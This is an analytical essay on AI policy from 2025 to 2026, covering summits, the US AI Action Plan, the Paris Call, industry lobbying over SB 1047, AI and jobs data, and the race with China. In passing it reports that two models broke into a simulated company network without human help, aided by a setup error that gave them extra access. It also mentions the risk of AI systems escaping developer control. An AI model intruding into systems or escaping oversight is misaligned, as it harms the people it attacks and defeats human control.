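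Most of the plan follows the Paris speech. It calls for fewer rules, faster construction of data centres and power supply, and exports of American AI to allies. It also directs officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risk. Those three subjects closely match parts of the Paris declaration, which makes the press reports about America's objections more believable.

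But the plan also specified which safety concerns the administration would keep, which Vance had not done in Paris. It called for CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also recommended research into how models work and how to control them, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus.

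Brundage had guessed in February that Vance might accept light measures against the most extreme risks, and the plan partly supported that guess. But its measures for AI companies relied mainly on testing and cooperation, and it did not require developers to prove a model was safe before releasing it.

### New Delhi and a new kind of intervention

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration, including China and, this time, the US and Britain. The text was general and its initiatives were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the US rejected global governance of AI.

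The American signature in New Delhi suggests that the administration, despite refusing to sign in Paris, could accept a joint statement with China and Europe if the wording suited it and demanded little. It does not show a return to the Bletchley agenda, because the summit there had moved even further than Paris towards development and access. Wildeford had expected India to repeat what he saw as France's mistakes, and he was largely right.

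GNA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026) reported that by June, Anthropic had restricted foreign access to some of its most advanced models at the direction of the US government. The step has some basis in Vance's Paris speech, in which he promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse. But it was still unexpected, because he had also offered the US as the world's partner of choice, which is hard to be while limiting what foreigners may use.

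The Anthropic case shows that the government would intervene with a leading American company when it judged the stakes high enough. But a limit on access is different from a testing requirement, and the case does not establish that developers had to pass a federal test before releasing a model. The 2025 plan had left testing largely to voluntary agreements between CAISI and the companies.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

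Macron had also changed his emphasis by then. In February 2025 he had called for lighter rules, but at the close of the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026 he asked for international regulation and said that no one could still ignore AI's effect on "our democracies and our societies". On 9 November he brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on a new text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

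The Paris Call names the dangers that the Paris declaration left out. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with attention to cyberattacks, "loss of control", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting a model down, including during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The text cites the Seoul commitments and other earlier efforts, but not the declaration from Macron's own summit 21 months before.

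Fewer governments signed this more demanding text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The declaration was still open to new signatories, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, joined the discussion. If the Dutch list is correct, Britain signed a text that dealt with the security questions it had found missing from the 2025 declaration.

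The US did not sign the Paris Call, though *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Three leading American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, did sign, but they did not give up much by doing so. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked teeth. It sets no shared limit on acceptable risk, and developers agreed to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

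In the week of Vance's speech, Wildeford wrote that sweeping changes in opinion about AI rarely last, and that he expected the consensus in 2026 to be "quite different" again. This was a safe prediction because he didn't specify how different. It came true most clearly in France, whose president had removed "safety" from a summit's title but later included the word in a declaration. It is less true of the US, which had kept testing models throughout 2025. Although the US was more willing to intervene by mid-2026, it still would not join an international agreement about severe risks.

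## The arguments against regulation: incumbents, uncertainty and China

The panel argued that AI should be regulated lightly because large companies want rules for their own benefit, nobody yet knows enough to write good ones, and China would overtake a country that held itself back. The speakers moved freely between these three reasons, but each depends on different evidence, so a listener could accept one and reject the others.

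### Who gains from safety rules

Critics of regulation argue, plausibly, that strict rules may protect large companies from competition, because these companies can pay for lawyers, audits and safety tests that would bankrupt a start-up. The leading AI companies could benefit from this protection and are prominent among those warning of danger, so the critics conclude that their warnings deserve little trust. In Paris, Vance said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents".

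On the All-In Podcast, Ravikant said that the leading companies wanted to "pull up the ladder behind them". He thought they believed their own warnings but had a motive to believe them. He also found it inconsistent that they called AI too dangerous for open models but safe enough for one private company to own. Palihapitiya suggested a different motive, saying that a few companies needed to raise another $30 billion or $40 billion and had to convince investors that they would be the gatekeepers of something enormous.

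A company's motive for warning about a danger is a good reason to give its warning less weight. If the company would say the same thing whether or not the danger existed, its statement is poor evidence, and people should look for better evidence. But the warning may still be true, just as burglaries happen even though burglar-alarm salesmen have a motive to talk about them.

Some of the other evidence comes from people who do not run AI companies. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) warned of "severe risks" from the next generation of AI and supported a California safety bill, SB 1047, as the "bare minimum". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google the year before.

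The hosts later responded to outsiders who supported regulation, too. In the May 2025 episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, Sacks described a network of safety groups that drew on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had personal ties to the AI company Anthropic, and wanted global regulation. Shared funding can produce shared opinions, but an argument that attributes a hidden motive to every supporter of regulation would also discredit the hosts, who invest in technology companies. Sacks conceded more in that episode than he had in February, calling loss of control and widespread job loss "legitimate things to worry about", though he thought people had exaggerated them.

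### The companies and SB 1047

SB 1047 offers a rough test of the claim that leading firms want safety rules. As The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explains, it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train or used very large amounts of computing power. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could help someone cause mass casualties or a highly damaging cyberattack. If safety rules mainly protect incumbents, the incumbents should have welcomed this one. Most did not:

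- OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.
- Google said the bill would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.
- Meta said it would discourage open models, because developers would fear liability for what other people did with them.
- Anthropic (2024) obtained several amendments and then wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain.
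- Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the bill, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a critical survey of the companies' lobbying.

Many small companies also opposed the bill. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter against it from the incubator Y Combinator, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that it would weaken America's global lead in technology. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

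Defenders of the capture argument can reply that a company may oppose one state bill and still want federal rules that it can shape. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. This is the best single example for Ravikant's case. Anthropic also partly fits the theory, because it called SB 1047's burden feasible "for companies like ours". But it said in the same letter that the bill would largely exempt smaller developers, so it is hard to see which competitors the bill would have kept out. The opponents' best answer was that start-ups build on free models and would suffer if large developers stopped releasing them.

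The companies' later behaviour fits the theory even less well. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but OpenAI opposed it. A California State Assembly analysis lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes to the bill. Meta fought New York's RAISE Act through affiliated groups, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), and OpenAI, Google and Meta all supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

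The industry then took the dispute over regulation into the 2026 midterm elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups. The donors included Anthropic, so the money did not all support the same policy. But Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that groups backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz were trying to block state rules and punish lawmakers who proposed them. Most of the Republicans whom AI groups supported lost, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

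Vance's advice to ask who benefits from a rule is therefore sound, but the same question applies when there is no rule. Judging by this record, most of the largest developers expected to gain more from weak regulation than from strict regulation.

Ravikant feared that a few companies would control AI even without regulation, because he expected the economics of training to concentrate control. He looked to open models as a counterweight, since small companies can build on them without permission from the leading companies. But he admitted it was unclear how a decentralised model could compete. Open models also depend on a developer who can afford to train them and is willing to give them away, and the developer cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

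### Writing rules under uncertainty

Sacks thought the European approach assumed that regulators could predict AI well enough to prevent its harms. "We just don't know enough yet to be able to do that," he said. He thought that if AI did hurt workers, the government could deal with the damage later.

Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 starts from much the same observation, that methods for reducing AI risk often look more like research problems than settled practice. But it recommends adaptable rules that require a company to have a safety plan and be honest about it, while letting the company decide what the plan contains. More detailed rules could follow in perhaps two or three years. This is a good reply to Sacks. Ignorance is a strong reason not to tell engineers exactly what to do, but governments can still make them run tests and report the results, since that is how governments would learn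 more.

The danger of waiting to regulate also depends on the kind of harm. A government can help people after they lose their jobs, though it may do so badly, but it cannot reverse an epidemic. Sacks made his case about jobs, where waiting is easiest to defend.

### The quarrel over jobs

The argument began when Calacanis said the US would lose millions of driving jobs within ten years and might have to admit fewer immigrants as a result. Sacks replied, "We don't know that," and called the forecast doomerism.

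But Sacks also predicted that new technology would bring productivity gains, change some jobs and eliminate others, and that the losses would be smaller than the other two effects because they always had been. That is a reasonable guess from history, but he had just called the technology too uncertain to regulate. The prediction also compares different things, since a country can grow much richer while a particular group of workers loses out. Sacks himself said that American companies had captured most of the productivity gains of the past thirty years, which he blamed on immigration, an explanation that economists dispute.

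Ravikant replied to Calacanis that Uber and DoorDash had only recently created many of the driving jobs in question. This is a fair point about ride-hailing and delivery, but truck driving is much older. Ravikant expected AI to create work at least as fast as it destroyed it, and advised job-seekers to learn AI tools and reapply to employers who had rejected them. Friedberg said his staff now did in minutes what had taken an analyst hours, and that the company used the time saved to make more things.

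Friedberg gave a fuller version of this argument in the May episode. If AI lets one software engineer produce twenty times as much, each dollar of salary earns a higher return, so companies will spend more on engineers. This works only if customers want the extra software. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the company did not have to reverse a larger share of them. The two studies suggest that Friedberg was right that engineers produce more with AI, but that sales may not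 keep up.

### What the employment data show

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. The paper compares jobs that are highly exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed ones. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the highly exposed jobs had fallen by 16% relative to the others, after adjusting for shocks to each firm. Experienced workers showed no such fall.

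The gap had grown to 19% by the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses data to June. The economists found no widespread job loss. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines were concentrated in work where AI substitutes for people. The gap remains when the economists exclude technology firms or account for interest rates, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of the trends also began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. The economists call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

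Studies of new graduates have reached different results. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to compare the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump, either on its own or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that for graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Such moves may explain some of the difference between the studies, since graduates who take lower-paying jobs are not counted as unemployed.

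Two broader counts also offer some support to each side. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend would predict. The researchers said that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain part of the shortfall. Those explanations are more plausible because white-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, when AI could do far less than it can now.

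The second count is a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI. This supports Sacks and Ravikant on the balance between losses and gains. But 3% of American workers is nearly five million people, so if the sample is representative, "millions" was not absurd. The survey also cannot count jobs that employers never advertised, because workers don't know they missed out on them.

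So far, Sacks has been right to doubt that AI would quickly cause mass unemployment, and Calacanis's forecast about drivers has until 2035 to come true. Calacanis made a better prediction in passing, when he said that companies like Google were keeping their teams the same size and having existing staff learn the tools. Ravikant called people who boasted that AI had let them stop hiring "moronic", but the strongest evidence of harm is now in slower hiring.

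Sacks's estimate of the technology has aged worse. He said in February 2025 that AI was so far "a better search engine" that also helped teenagers cheat on essays, which was already too modest. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors note that the best score on a standard test of programming problems rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. However, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

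Sacks also said there was no evidence yet that agents could work unsupervised and replace people. That part of his case has held up better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

### The race with China

Vance wrote his post on X to answer talk of a "civil war" between populists and technologists in Trump's movement. He opposed replacing American workers with cheap labour but favoured productivity, so he saw little conflict between the two camps. He did not explain why a rival's six-month lead would be worse than the risks of AI.

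Palihapitiya's reason was that a country needs economic and military supremacy to thrive, and that both rest on technological supremacy. Without them, he said, "societies crumble". His examples were DeepSeek and a US Army headset programme, worth about $22 billion, that Microsoft was handing over to the defence start-up Anduril. Technology does contribute to power, but a country doesn't need supremacy to thrive. Only one country can be supreme at a time, and Canada, where Palihapitiya grew up, has thrived without it. The headset contract is weak evidence about rivalry between nations, because it moved from one American company to another.

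Sacks called his own position techno-realism. Trying to stop AI was "like ordering the tides to stop", he said, and if America didn't build it, China or someone else would. He concluded that it was better to lead. His argument against safety rules needs four claims:

- China is close behind the US.
- Safety rules would slow American companies.
- China would not adopt similar rules.
- Falling behind would be worse than the harms the rules might prevent.

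Sacks said in February 2025 that China was perhaps only months behind, and recent estimates also put the gap at months. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the full gap is probably larger.

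The difference in computing power is much greater. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The figure compares two sites rather than two countries, but it suggests that chips hold China back more than regulation does. If a six-month lead is as valuable as Vance believed, the administration's decision to loosen limits on chip exports may threaten that lead more than a safety test would.

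The claim that any safety rule slows America is the weakest part of the argument. Even OpenAI, in its letter against SB 1047, said that a clear federal framework would help the US keep its advantage over China. Several leading American companies signed the EU's code of practice for advanced models, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and American models are still ahead. This shows that the US can lead under light duties, but not that it could under a licensing system that held up every release for months.

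In 2024, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and Chinese open models took the lead anyway. Raschka estimates that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the leading closed models, twice as far behind as China's Kimi.

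Sacks was right that nothing obliges China to copy American rules, but China has its own. Since 2023 it has required companies to carry out security assessments and register with the authorities before offering AI services to the public if those services could influence opinion. These rules burden Chinese developers, but they mainly protect the Communist Party from unwelcome political content, so they are no substitute for tests of weapons risks.

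Whether falling behind China is worse than the risks of AI depends on the risk. A lead helps protect against what the Chinese government might do with AI, but it helps much less in preventing a powerful system from escaping its developers' control. An American system could escape too, and haste would make that more likely. Sacks said the debate between optimists and pessimists was mostly academic because AI would arrive either way. Even if he is right, governments can still influence how carefully companies build it.

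### Open models or American control

Ravikant agreed with Sacks that AI was inevitable. He said DeepSeek had shown that cutting off chips and talent only made Chinese engineers more efficient. But he wanted to "tweak" the idea of America winning. He said the best way to win was to be open, and that an open technology would leak to China and India. He thought America would still come out ahead because technology businesses have network effects, meaning a product becomes more valuable as more people use it.

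Sacks accepted this at once, and he and Friedberg pointed to the internet, an open technology on which American companies became dominant. He agreed too quickly, because he had just said that since AI was going to happen, "we wanna control it", and a developer gives up most of its control over a model by publishing the weights. Vance had also promised in Paris to protect American AI from theft, but that protection would mean little for models that anyone may download.

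The comparison with the internet is also weaker than it sounds. Google and Amazon became powerful by building services on open standards they didn't own, and those services drew in users, sellers and advertisers. But someone who downloads an open model can run it without dealing with its maker, and can later switch to a better one. Openness may well spread AI more widely, as Ravikant hoped, but at the end of 2026 the open model that spreads best on its merits is Chinese.
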